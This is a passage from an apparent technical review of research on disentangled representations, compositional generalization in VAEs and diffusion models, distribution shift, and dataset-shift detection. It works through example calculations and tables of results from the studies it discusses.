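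The easiest test on dSprites divided each factor's range into three parts, giving 3⁵ = 243 blocks, and left one block of small ellipses in a corner out of training. All the models could draw those ellipses. A harder test left out every square in the right half of the frame, which removed a sixth of the images. The models had seen squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but they failed to draw squares on the right. They also failed to extrapolate to factor values outside the training range.

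Models with more disentangled latents didn't perform better, but they made different mistakes. Models with mixed latents tended to draw a blob in the right place, while better disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen in that position. Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and trained a decoder directly on the true factor values, which are perfectly disentangled. That decoder couldn't draw the missing squares either.

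Schott and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between DCI disentanglement and R² across their models. But the correlation varied between datasets and splits, and the disentangled models generally did worse than networks trained directly on labels. When the researchers gave the small prediction network the true factor values instead of latents, it scored above 0.99 on every split. So the small network can handle new combinations, and the errors must come from the encoder.

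A follow-up by Montero's group, *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), examined the encoder directly. To get highly disentangled models, the researchers trained them to reproduce one image with a single factor, such as shape, taken from another. They left some factor combinations out of training and checked which latent values the encoder gave them. The encoder tended to place these combinations among ones it had seen, most clearly on dSprites and Shapes3D.

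The researchers also trained one encoder on its own to predict the true factors, and another to work with a frozen decoder that had already learned the full dataset. Both encoders failed on the missing combinations. Together with the 2021 result, this shows that either half of the model can fail even when the other half is as good as possible. Tonnaer found a partial exception in a thesis on VAEs that learn from transformations such as rotations. The encoder often handled unseen combinations sensibly, although the decoder struggled to generate images of them.

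A model's success depends strongly on which factors are involved. Montero and colleagues trained models on Shapes3D without any scenes that combined warm-coloured floors with cold-coloured walls, and the models still reconstructed these scenes correctly. In MPI3D, models could also combine a cylinder with a background colour they had never seen behind it. Floor and wall cover different pixels, so a model can learn each colour separately, but shape and position together determine the same pixels, so the model has to learn how they interact.

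This also explains an apparent conflict between two results on Shapes3D. The median composition score in the study by Schott and colleagues was 1.00, although the split left out 68% of the images, while Montero's models failed when only the oblong objects in about half of the colours were left out. Schott's split involved the three colours and the viewing angle but not the object's shape, whereas Montero's required the models to combine shape with colour on the same object. Whether the factors affect the same pixels matters more than the share of missing images.

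The question is still open for other model designs. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the link between disentanglement and generalization to new combinations as unclear. It instead presents a network that stores a property, such as colour, separately from its value.

### Training on correlated factors

Real data usually contain every combination of factor values, but some are rare, such as tall people with small feet. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) reproduced this imbalance by sampling the grids of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D unevenly, so that two factors were correlated. They trained 4,260 models on the resulting datasets.

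A VAE has a reason to mix such factors. Take the earlier example of a shape's position f₁ and size f₂, both with mean 0 and variance 1, but now with a correlation of 0.8. The rotated values are

r₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2, with variance 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

r₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2, with variance 1 + 0.8 = 1.8

Their covariance is zero, so r₁ and r₂ are independent. A model with independent latents can therefore reproduce the data exactly if its latents follow r₁ and r₂. If they follow position and size instead, the model also generates large shapes on the far left, which hardly ever occur in the data. The probability it wastes on such images lowers its average log-likelihood by −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.51 nats (0.74 bits) per image. Träuble and colleagues proved that, in general, a model with independent latents can match correlated data perfectly only if it is entangled.

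This is worse than in the impossibility theorem for independent factors, where a disentangled model fits the data as well as an entangled one.

In the experiments, one latent often followed the main trend of both factors rising together, and another followed the small deviations from it. The table shows how hard it was to separate the two correlated factors using the latents, and higher scores mean more entanglement. The spread σ measures how far the pairs fall from a straight line, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation.

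| Correlated factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the two arm joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 to 0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D but small on the other two datasets, where even the uncorrelated factors are fairly entangled. Standard disentanglement scores average over all the factors, so the problem may not show up in them, and a user with correlated data has to check each pair of factors separately.

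The researchers corrected much of the mixing with only 100 labelled images. They fitted a linear model that mapped the two mixed latents to the two factors, which lowered the score on Shapes3D from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels, it fell only to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differ in one factor worked even better and often gave perfect DCI scores, although the pairs followed the same correlation as the rest of the data.

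Träuble and colleagues report a result that looks more hopeful than Montero's. They tested the best disentangled of 180 models trained on the strongly correlated Shapes3D data on large objects at small viewing angles, a combination it had never seen. The model reconstructed these images correctly, and their latent values continued the regular pattern of the training images. But size and viewing angle both change gradually, so the model could extend a trend, which isn't possible for a categorical factor such as whether a shape is a square or an ellipse. The detailed analysis also covers only one model.

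### The same methods on controlled and real data

The models described so far had to report the factor that had shifted. In many applications, a model only has to ignore it, for example when a model trained on red and green shapes must recognise a blue one. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on this task.

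The researchers used four controlled datasets and two collected ones. In dSprites (with added colours), Shapes3D and MPI3D, the model predicts the object's shape while its colour shifts. In SmallNORB, it predicts the type of toy while the lighting or viewing direction shifts. They call all four synthetic, although SmallNORB and their version of MPI3D consist of photographs. The collected datasets are Camelyon17, in which the model looks for tumour cells in images from different hospitals, and iWildCam, in which it identifies animals photographed by automatic cameras in different places.

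Three shifts were created for each dataset. In the first, shape and colour go together in all but a small number, N, of the training images. N is at least 1, because with no exceptions it would be impossible to tell whether the label refers to the shape or the colour. In the second, called low-data drift, some colours appear in only N training images. In the third, those colours don't appear in training at all. The test set always has an even mix of colours.

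Wiles and colleagues ran every method with five seeds and found no overall winner, but some methods beat an ordinary ResNet, a common type of image network, fairly often:

- Pretraining on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, helped most when colours were rare or missing.
- For spurious correlations, the best method was a generator that redraws each training image with another value of the shifting factor, such as a red heart in blue.
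- Simple random changes to the images, such as cropping and shifting the colours, helped in all three cases.

More complicated methods improved results little. Several try to learn features that carry no information about the hospital or colour, and these rarely did much better than simple random changes to the images. The β-VAE, the only disentanglement method in the study, also gave little or no improvement.

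Results on the controlled datasets, such as dSprites and MPI3D, were a poor guide to choosing a method for the two collected ones. With unseen values, pretraining did best on all four controlled datasets. On Camelyon17, the best methods were random changes to the images or a method that hides from the classifier which hospital an image came from. On iWildCam, a vision transformer (a newer type of network) and a very simple network did best.

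The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used a larger ResNet on the collected datasets and, for unseen values, also chose their settings differently. Still, the role of colour plausibly explains some of the difference in results. Random colour changes were essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D, where colour is unrelated to shape, but harmful on Camelyon17, where colour may help to identify cells. Even among the controlled datasets, inverting the colours helped on dSprites and Shapes3D but not on MPI3D or SmallNORB.

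Even the choice of label can decide the result. When Wiles and colleagues swapped the label and the shifting factor on dSprites, so that models predicted colour and were tested on a new shape, all the methods were almost perfect. Unlike shape, colour can be determined from a single pixel inside the object. Calling a method robust on dSprites therefore means little without naming the label and the factor that shifts. The averages over all six datasets also need careful interpretation, since four of the six are controlled.

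Later work has made the shifts harder by combining them. For example, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) starts from the same three shifts and studies what happens when several occur together.

### More data, larger models and pretraining

Since these studies, researchers have usually improved image models by using more data and larger networks. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested whether more data helps with new combinations. They chose two factors with n values each and showed the model only k combinations per value. With three shapes, three colours and k = 2, for example, each shape appears in two of the three colours. They used dSprites (hearts only, to avoid its symmetries), Shapes3D and three other datasets.

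With n = 3 and k = 2, a ResNet trained from scratch was almost perfect on the combinations it had seen, but its accuracy on the missing ones fell sharply for some factors. Even with four times as many images, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80%.

However, that experiment used k = 1, so each shape came in only one colour. A network can then label every training image correctly by using colour alone, and adding more images of the same kind can't reveal the mistake. Wiles and colleagues avoided this case by requiring at least one exception. The result is weak evidence about the effect of extra data when the combinations are more varied.

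More combinations did help. When training covered more than about three quarters of them, accuracy on the rest rose above 90% on most of the datasets. Uselis and colleagues also found that the networks' representations became more additive, meaning that the representation of a red heart was close to the sum of one part for "red" and one for "heart". In a perfectly additive representation, the missing cells follow from simple arithmetic:

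red square = blue square + (red heart − blue heart)

They proved that two combinations per value are then enough for a classifier to classify all the others correctly, if the parts point in sufficiently different directions. But their networks became strongly additive only after seeing most of the combinations, when the ability to generalize from a few is least needed. The accuracies are also somewhat optimistic, because they picked the best stage of training by its results on the test combinations.

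The researchers then tested large pretrained models, including DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. They kept these models frozen and trained small classifiers on their representations. All the pretrained models did better on missing combinations than the network trained from scratch, but none was perfect. CLIP was best with colour, and DINOv2 with shape, size and orientation. Both still improved when the classifiers' training data included more combinations.

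Other results for pretraining are less favourable. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tests many networks on MPI3D with some pairs of factor values missing from training. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy in percent.

| Network | Pretrained | Familiar combinations | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | no | 99.99 | 45.5 |
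| ResNet-101 | no | 99.97 | 35.0 |
| ResNet-101 | yes | 99.93 | 16.4 |
| ResNet-152 | no | 99.95 | 34.9 |
| ResNet-152 | yes | 99.92 | 18.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | no | 100.00 | 50.3 |
| Vision transformer | no | 98.76 | 24.3 |

The number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers. The larger ResNets did no better than the smallest, and pretraining roughly halved the accuracy of the two large ones on unseen combinations. The standard errors are about 3 to 6 points, so the differences between the ResNets without pretraining are uncertain, but the drop with pretraining is too large to be noise.

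Schott and colleagues had also found that pretraining had mixed effects. It raised the extrapolation score of a 50-layer ResNet from 0.22 to 0.54 on the MPI3D photographs but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.46 on Shapes3D. One possible reason for the disagreement is that they retrained the whole network on the benchmark, while Uselis and colleagues left the pretrained part unchanged. Retraining on a few combinations may overwrite features that would have helped with the others. The pretraining also differed, since CLIP and DINOv2 learned from far more varied images than ImageNet contains.

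Researchers now apply the same kind of split to image generators. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), for instance, divides Shapes3D into 240 combinations of colour, shape and size and tests generators on combinations that differ from the training set in one or two factors.

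## Using simple shapes to find out what image generators learn

An image generator produces pictures instead of labels, so researchers must work out what each picture shows before they can score it. With simple shapes, a short program can often do this. Researchers choose how often each property occurs in the training images, train the generator, and compare those frequencies with the ones in its output.

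In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) borrowed this approach from experiments on human perception. They compare p(z), the distribution of a property z such as the number of dots in the training images, with q(z), its distribution in the generated images. Their datasets have at most 500 values or combinations of z and between 100,000 and a million images, so the training images are enough to estimate p(z) almost exactly. If q(z) differs from p(z), the reason is the method's inductive bias, not a shortage of data.

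They trained VAEs and generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another learns to distinguish them from the training images. Programs measured colour, size and position in the output, and three people independently judged number and shape. The two kinds of model gave fairly similar results.

### Number, colour and size

In the simplest experiments, one property had the same value in every training image while the others varied. When every training image showed six dots, the generated images showed four to nine. Rendered scenes of solid objects from the CLEVR dataset gave a similar result. The errors tended slightly towards too many objects, and their spread grew with the number of objects in the training images. Zhao and colleagues point out that monkeys' judgements of number show the same pattern.

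To test colour, Zhao and colleagues used discs divided like a pie chart, with a fixed share of red. The red shares in the output followed a bell curve around the training value, and the curve was narrower for training values of 10% and 90% than for those in between. The researchers relate this to Weber's law, under which people are sensitive to relative rather than absolute changes. The fit is loose, because applying the law to the red share alone would make the curve widest at 90%. Disc positions stayed close to the training value on both sides, and sizes also stayed close to it, with some excess of larger discs.

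With two training values far apart, such as 30% and 90% red, the output was about what the researchers would get by training on each value separately and mixing the results:

q(z) ≈ Σᵥ p(v) · r(z | v)

Here r(z | v) is the output distribution after training on the value v alone. The formula failed for red shares of 30% and 40%. The two peaks merged into one that was narrower than predicted, and the most common share became 35%, which no training image had.

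### Does the model draw yellow cubes?

Zhao and colleagues also ask what happens when a model trains on red spheres, yellow spheres and red cubes. Suppose each makes up a third of the images. A model that only reproduces the training combinations never draws a yellow cube. If a model instead treats shape and colour as independent but keeps the frequency of each, a third of its images show cubes and a third show yellow objects, so one ninth show yellow cubes.

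The researchers found that the outcome depended on how many different combinations the training set contained. The disc images had 5 sizes, 9 × 9 positions and 5 proportions of red, which gives 2,025 possible combinations. The researchers trained on between 10 and 400 of these, and did the same with images of three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. They measured *recall*, the share of training combinations that the model also generates, and *precision*, the share of generated combinations that were in the training set.

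Recall was very high throughout. With 10 to 20 training combinations, precision was high too, so the models reproduced the training set almost exactly. With about 100, they generated many new combinations. Halving or doubling the number of images made no difference, and neither did increasing the network from 3 million to 24 million parameters.

A test on CLEVR most closely resembles the yellow cube example. Each scene had two objects, and one pair of shapes appeared in only about a quarter of the possible colour pairs. For example, when a torus appeared next to a cone, the torus was always blue and the cone always red. The model seldom gave the restricted shapes new colours when there were 4 pairs of shapes and 4 pairs of colours, but with 9 of each, it gave them all the colours about equally often. It still drew the restricted shapes about as often as they had occurred in training, as in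 the calculation above. These results suggest that a GAN trained on just three combinations would rarely, if ever, draw a yellow cube.

It is unclear whether an image generator should draw a combination of features that is missing from its training data. The combination may be missing by chance or because it doesn't exist, as in Zhao and colleagues' example of objects that come only in certain colours. The training images alone don't show which case applies.

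### The order in which new combinations appear

Newer generators take instructions, which removes this ambiguity because the user asks for the yellow cube. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on 5,000 images of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. Each instruction was a list of three digits, one for each property, so a misunderstanding of language could not affect the results. They call a factor a *concept*.

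The *concept distance* between two combinations is the number of concepts in which they differ. The training set contained large red circles and the three combinations at distance 1 from them: large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles. Of the four missing combinations, three are at distance 1 from the nearest training combination, and the small blue triangle is at distance 2.

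The researchers score each image by using three classifiers to estimate the probabilities that its shape, colour and size are correct, then multiplying these probabilities. If the model draws a small red triangle when asked for a small blue one, the score might be 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, although the average of the three probabilities is 0.65.

By the fourth pass through the training data, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes. But it drew almost everything in red, the colour of most training images, until about the tenth pass. Around the twentieth pass, it began to use blue correctly for the missing combinations at distance 1. Small blue triangles appeared suddenly around the fortieth.

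Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness by the multiplication. If a model has probability p of acquiring each of n independent abilities at every step, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 0.05, the probability of having one ability is 0.40 after 10 steps, 0.64 after 20 and 0.87 after 40. The probability of having three such abilities together at those steps is 0.06, 0.26 and 0.66. The combined ability starts late and then catches up quickly, even though the probability of having each individual ability rises without a sudden jump.

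This explains only some of the results. By the twentieth pass, the model could draw small blue circles and large blue triangles, so it had used every ability that a small blue triangle needs. Under the formula, an ability works everywhere once the model has it, so small blue triangles should have appeared at the same time. The classifiers show that colour delayed them for another twenty passes, apparently because the model had to learn blue again for small triangles.

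The model also had difficulty with rare concepts. The researchers varied the number of large blue circles in the training set from 0 to 300. About 10 were enough for the model to start changing colours, but changing shapes required more examples, with a clear threshold. In another experiment, the only small shapes in training were triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on small circles did not fix this, because the model then forgot other things it had learned.

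On CelebA, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the concepts, the model again mostly learned combinations at distance 1 before the one at distance 2. It learned one of the distance-1 combinations before the training combinations, and Okawa and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of women in the data. They compare their shapes to laboratory mice, which are useful for forming hypotheses about people but not for confirming them.

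### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, followed the training more closely. At intervals, they had the model generate the same combination many times and plotted how often the colour was right against how often the size was right. The points lie in a *concept space*, which has one axis for each concept, and form a path that shows which concept the model learns first.

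They also defined the *concept signal*, which measures how strongly a concept affects the image:

σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|

G is the program that turns the concept values z into an image. Making red and blue more different raises the signal for colour, and making large and small shapes more different raises it for size. In both cases, the models learned the concept in fewer training steps. VAEs similarly first learn the factors that change the most pixels.

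The main experiment has the same structure as the yellow-cube question. Park and colleagues trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each, and asked them for small blue circles. At first the models drew a combination from the training set, which the researchers call *concept memorization*. If size had the stronger signal, they drew small red circles. Later in training, their output shifted sharply towards small blue circles.

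Park and colleagues suspected that the models could already draw small blue circles at this turn, before they did so on request. They tried two other ways of getting the models to draw them. They exaggerated the colour in the instruction, for example by changing the amounts of red, green and blue from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). They also added or subtracted the part of the model's internal activations that represents a concept such as blue.

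With ordinary instructions, some of the five runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. With either of the other methods, all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Neither method worked before then, so the methods alone can't have produced the circles. The researchers also moved the part of the finished model that processes instructions into earlier versions of the model. Ordinary instructions then worked from about 6,000 steps too, which suggests that the last stage of training mainly connects the instructions to something the model can already draw.

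The model needed a stronger request for blue than the one it had learned from, so a test that uses only one way of prompting can underestimate what a model can draw. The term "hidden capability" makes this result sound more dramatic than it is, since a user who tried a few settings could have found it by accident.

Incomplete captions made the problem worse. When Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from some captions of red triangles, the model began to treat red as part of what makes a triangle. As they removed more, the triangles it drew when asked for blue ones turned purple and then red. With half of these captions incomplete, exaggerated instructions worked in all five runs after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary instructions still failed in three of the five after 2,000.

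Park and colleagues repeated the main test on CelebA, leaving women with hats out of the training set. The model still didn't draw them on request after two million training steps, but interventions on its activations produced them from about 500,000 steps. This is better evidence than the shapes alone, though it still comes from a small model with two concepts. Park and colleagues note that real concepts often form hierarchies or describe relations between objects, which their design leaves out.

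Okawa and colleagues recommend training for longer so that models learn underrepresented groups. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, found a drawback to longer training. Using artificial data with a known distribution, they showed that during one stage of training, generated samples move unusually close to individual training examples even though the error on new data is still falling. Models first learn coarse structure, which depends little on the particular training examples, and then fine details, which depend on them more and more. Stopping at the lowest test error may therefore not be enough to protect private training data.

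### Attempts to confirm the findings in larger models

In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) directly followed up this work, using captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". Their dataset had 1,000 images for each of 54 combinations. They compared prompting with *steering*, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activations. They kept the model frozen and searched for the numbers that most improved its reconstruction of example images of the target.

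Prompts worked more than 90% of the time on the balanced data. As the researchers made one concept rarer, success fell slowly until the concept appeared in about 1% of the images, then dropped quickly. When no training image had a square in front, prompts for one always failed, but steering still worked more than half the time. Leaving concepts out of the captions made both methods less successful. If the captions mentioned fewer than two of the four concepts, success fell below 30% on average.

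Okawa and colleagues suggested that developers who filter harmful images out of a training set may not need to find every one, because a model won't learn a concept that is rare enough. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues show that a model may have learned a concept even if prompts fail to produce it. However, their steering method needs example images of the target, which may supply some of what the model lacks.

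The rarity threshold and the effect of incomplete captions also appeared on CelebA. For Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, the evidence is mainly examples in which steering improved pictures of a beaker, a person walking left and a grey rainbow. Nobody outside the lab controls how often these subjects occur in Stable Diffusion's training data, so the examples can't test the 1% threshold.

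The wording of instructions may also matter. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* replaces exact lists of factor values with text processed by a language encoder. With this change, one kind of diffusion model generated new combinations of simple shapes less accurately, and incomplete descriptions reduced accuracy further.

*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) tests more directly for the same mechanism in small and large models. It trains models on CLEVR scenes and asks them for more objects than any training image contained. In the models that succeeded, the change at each place in the image depended mainly on nearby pixels and on the part of the instruction about that place. Forcing a failing model to work this way made it succeed, so the link is causal. In SDXL, a large version of Stable Diffusion, the dependence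 on the relevant part of the instruction was mostly absent at the pixel level, but there was some evidence of it in the model's internal features.

In the most thorough study of shapes so far, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models to draw shapes of a requested kind, size, colour, number, position or angle. The table shows how accurately the models drew one property in new combinations, depending on what share of all combinations the training set included.

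| Combined properties | Scored property | 25% of combinations | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour and number | number | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| position and size | size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| position and angle | angle | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100.0% |
| position and shape | shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100.0% |
| shape and number | shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

The last row is an exception, partly because many of the drawn objects touched and the scoring program counted them as one. For colour with shape, Sethi and colleagues also kept the total number of images fixed. Models that saw more combinations did better even though they saw fewer images of each, while adding images of the same combinations gave no consistent gain. Zhao and colleagues had found the same for GANs and VAEs eight years earlier, so this is one of the better supported results in the field.

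Some of the older results no longer hold for models that take instructions. When asked for a number of circles within the training range of two to seven, they always drew the right number. Values outside the training range remained difficult. Models trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels succeeded up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above, and training on eight times as many images didn't help. For circle counts outside the training range, accuracy averaged 52.5%, but one of the three seeds failed on every new count except zero.

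An unfamiliar value usually affected only its own property, as it had for encoders, but position was the exception. When Sethi and colleagues asked for a familiar size at a position outside the training range, the size was right only 8.9% of the time.

The researchers also tested eight pretrained text-to-image models. None followed the requested size, and the best drew the right number of objects 58% of the time. Large models therefore have trouble with the same properties, but this doesn't confirm the explanation, since they didn't control those models' training data.

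Zhao and colleagues' method carries over to other settings more easily than their results do, because it requires only a way to label the output. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) compares how often attributes occur in training images and in generated ones, using CelebA and a set of fashion images. Most of the shifts in frequency were small. They were larger for a GAN and small diffusion models than for large diffusion models, even when standard measures of image quality were similar.

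### Blindspots in large image generators

All these studies begin with properties that someone chose. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) instead used a model to find the properties. They took 10,000 images from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, and gave the captions to four generators trained on it: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They then ran the real and generated images through the image network DINOv2 and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to express its activations in terms of 32,000 learned concepts.

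For each concept k, they compared its average activation in the two sets of images:

δ(k) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = average in generated images − average in real images

A value of 0.5 means the averages are equal. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.2 in either direction.

All four generators had both suppressed and exaggerated blindspots, with a longer tail on the suppressed side. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, while exaggerated ones included palm trees, wood textures and dark shadows under animals. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar blindspots (their δ values had a correlation of 0.82), but Stable Diffusion 1.5 was less similar to PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46). Cooking pans were missing only from Kandinsky's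 images.

Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to have larger differences, especially among suppressed concepts. This fits the experiments with rare shapes and colours, but it is only a correlation. The researchers measured rarity in their 10,000 images rather than in the full training data, and averages for rare concepts are less reliable.

The definition's thresholds will also miss many rare concepts unless the researchers rescaled the SAE activations. Raw activations are never negative, so a concept that averages below 2.2 in the real images can't count as suppressed, even if the generator never draws it. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find only concepts that DINOv2 and the SAE represent well. Some differences also come from captions too vague for any generator to reproduce the original image. Generated shapes avoid both problems because the researchers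 know what each image should contain.

### Do findings about VAEs on dSprites hold for tables?

Researchers also use simple shapes to study how a generator works inside, but the other data that generators handle can differ even more from those shapes. Many VAEs now process tables, for example to fill in missing values. In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared dSprites with four tables about incomes, credit defaults, bank marketing and wine. They trained five kinds of VAE on each dataset with three seeds, for a total of 75 models, and looked for *circuits*, the routes by which information about a group of inputs reaches the output.

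They intervened in four ways:

- They shifted a group of related inputs, such as a person's financial data, and recorded how the latents changed.
- They moved one latent up to three spreads to either side of its mean and recorded the average change in the output, which they call causal effect strength (CES).
- They replaced one encoder layer's activations with those from another example.
- They shifted a group of inputs while holding one layer at its original activations, to see how much of the effect passes through that layer.

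The β-VAE with β = 4 showed the biggest difference. It worked almost as well as an ordinary VAE on dSprites, but on the tables its latents lost much of their effect.

| Data | CES: VAE | CES: β-VAE | Reconstruction error: VAE | Reconstruction error: β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 0.078 | 0.0003 | 0.477 | 0.951 |
| Credit defaults | 0.160 | 0.087 | 0.246 | 0.523 |
| Bank marketing | 0.130 | 0.029 | 0.297 | 0.791 |
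| Wine | 0.173 | 0.056 | 0.361 | 0.867 |
| dSprites | 0.168 | 0.133 | 0.246 | 0.260 |

On the income data, changing the β-VAE's latents barely changed the output. Across all 75 models, CES and reconstruction error were correlated at −0.886, so CES largely reflects whether a model has learned to reconstruct its data at all. Roy and colleagues regard the poor reconstruction as part of the mechanism, because the strong penalty leaves the latents with too little information and the output then hardly depends on them.

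The methods also ranked somewhat differently on the tables and dSprites. DIP-VAE-II had the highest CES on the tables but tied with the ordinary VAE on dSprites. Roy and colleagues write that the β-VAE was worst on tables by every metric, but in their results it had the highest *modularity* there, a score for how far each latent responds to only one group of inputs.

Average modularity was about 26% lower on the tables (0.092) than on dSprites (0.125), although the researchers put the gap at roughly 50% in their abstract. They attribute the gap to correlations between columns in real tables, such as education and occupation, whereas the factors of dSprites are independent. The score is hard to interpret because most of it doesn't depend on meaningful groups. When the researchers assigned inputs to groups at random, average modularity over all the models fell only from 0.099 to 0.080.

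The dSprites groups are also odd because they consist of pixels. The researchers assigned each pixel to the factor that affects it most and then shifted those pixels, although they could have changed the factor itself. A dSprites shape fills only a small part of the frame, so a decoder that always drew black would have an error far below 0.25 on pixels of 0 and 1. The reported reconstruction errors are therefore probably on some other scale, which makes it risky to compare the size of CES between dSprites and the tables. Comparing two methods on the same data is safer, and the β-VAE clearly fails on the tables in that comparison.

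Holding a layer fixed was uninformative on every dataset, including dSprites. These encoders pass information through one layer after another, so fixing any layer blocks the whole effect. An earlier study by two of the researchers used convolutional encoders and did not reveal this problem. The problem comes from the network's design and would affect both images and tables.

Roy and colleagues state that their findings about images should be treated as findings about dSprites until someone repeats them on other image data. They used three seeds, kept the number of latents at ten, and judged the latents' usefulness only with a simple classifier. They also tested only one β above 1, so a weaker penalty might avoid the collapse.

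## Detecting that incoming data have changed

Once a model is in use, its inputs may drift from its training data, and users rarely have fresh labels to reveal a fall in accuracy. They can instead look for changes in the inputs. *Dataset-shift detection* compares a sample of new inputs with a sample of old ones, while *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* judges each input separately.

A change in the distribution and an unfamiliar input can each occur without the other. If small shapes become more common in a stream of dSprites images, the distribution has changed even though every image looks familiar. A photograph of a cat among 10,000 dSprites images is clearly foreign, but it hardly changes the sample as a whole.

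### A worked example with ten latents

Tests that compare two samples lose power when each input has thousands of pixels, so researchers usually reduce each image to a few numbers and test whether those numbers have the same distribution in both samples.

Suppose a VAE trained on dSprites has ten latents, one of which tracks only size. Each of the six sizes makes up 1/6 of the old images. In the new images, the smallest size makes up 1/3 and the other five make up 2/15 each. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the old and new images on one latent at a time. Its statistic is the largest gap, across all values of that latent, between the share of old images at or below a value and the share of new images at or below the same value.

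| Cumulative share up to size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old images | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 1 |
| New images | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.600 | 0.733 | 0.867 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.167 | 0.133 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0 |

The expected KS distance is therefore about 0.167. The other nine latents haven't changed, but chance will produce small gaps in them too. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the level by the number of tests, so a single latent raises the alarm only if it passes at 0.5%. For two samples of n images each, the usual approximation for the threshold at level a is

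threshold = √(−½ ln(a/2)) · √(2/n) = 1.73 · √(2/n) for a = 0.005

With 500 images per sample, the threshold is about 0.109, and the test detects the shift about 98% of the time. With 100 images per sample, the threshold is 0.245, and the test detects the same shift only about 10% of the time. The expected distance reaches the threshold at about 216 images per sample. A larger old sample also helps and is usually easy to get. Comparing 100 new images with 10,000 old ones lowers the threshold to 0.174, which raises the chance of detection to a little under 50%.

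The example depends on disentanglement. Suppose two latents hold the sum and the difference of size and horizontal position, each scaled to the same spread. The shift in size now appears in both latents, but variation in position blurs it, and the expected distance in each falls to about 0.085. That is below the threshold for 500 images, so finding the shift depends largely on luck. The expected distance reaches the threshold only at about 840 images. The user also can't tell what changed, because a shift in position would move the same two latents. If two latents each hold a full copy of size, however, the shift is still as easy to detect and identify.

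### Comparing reductions and tests

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many versions of this procedure on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They altered only the new sample. Some shifts added random noise, and others rotated, moved and enlarged the images. Others used adversarial images, which have small changes designed to fool a classifier. In "knock-out" shifts, they removed some or all of the images of one class. Most shifts came in several strengths and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images.

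The reductions included PCA, random projections, and trained and untrained autoencoders. Another reduction used the probabilities that the classifier already in use assigned to the ten classes, so it needed no extra model. It extended an earlier method called black-box shift detection (BBSD). The researchers also trained a *domain classifier* to tell old images from new ones, and tested whether it did better than chance on images it hadn't seen.

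For reductions with several numbers, they ran either separate KS tests with the Bonferroni correction or a joint test, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With a similarity measure k for pairs of images, the MMD statistic is

MMD² = average k within the old sample + average k within the new sample − 2 · average k between the samples

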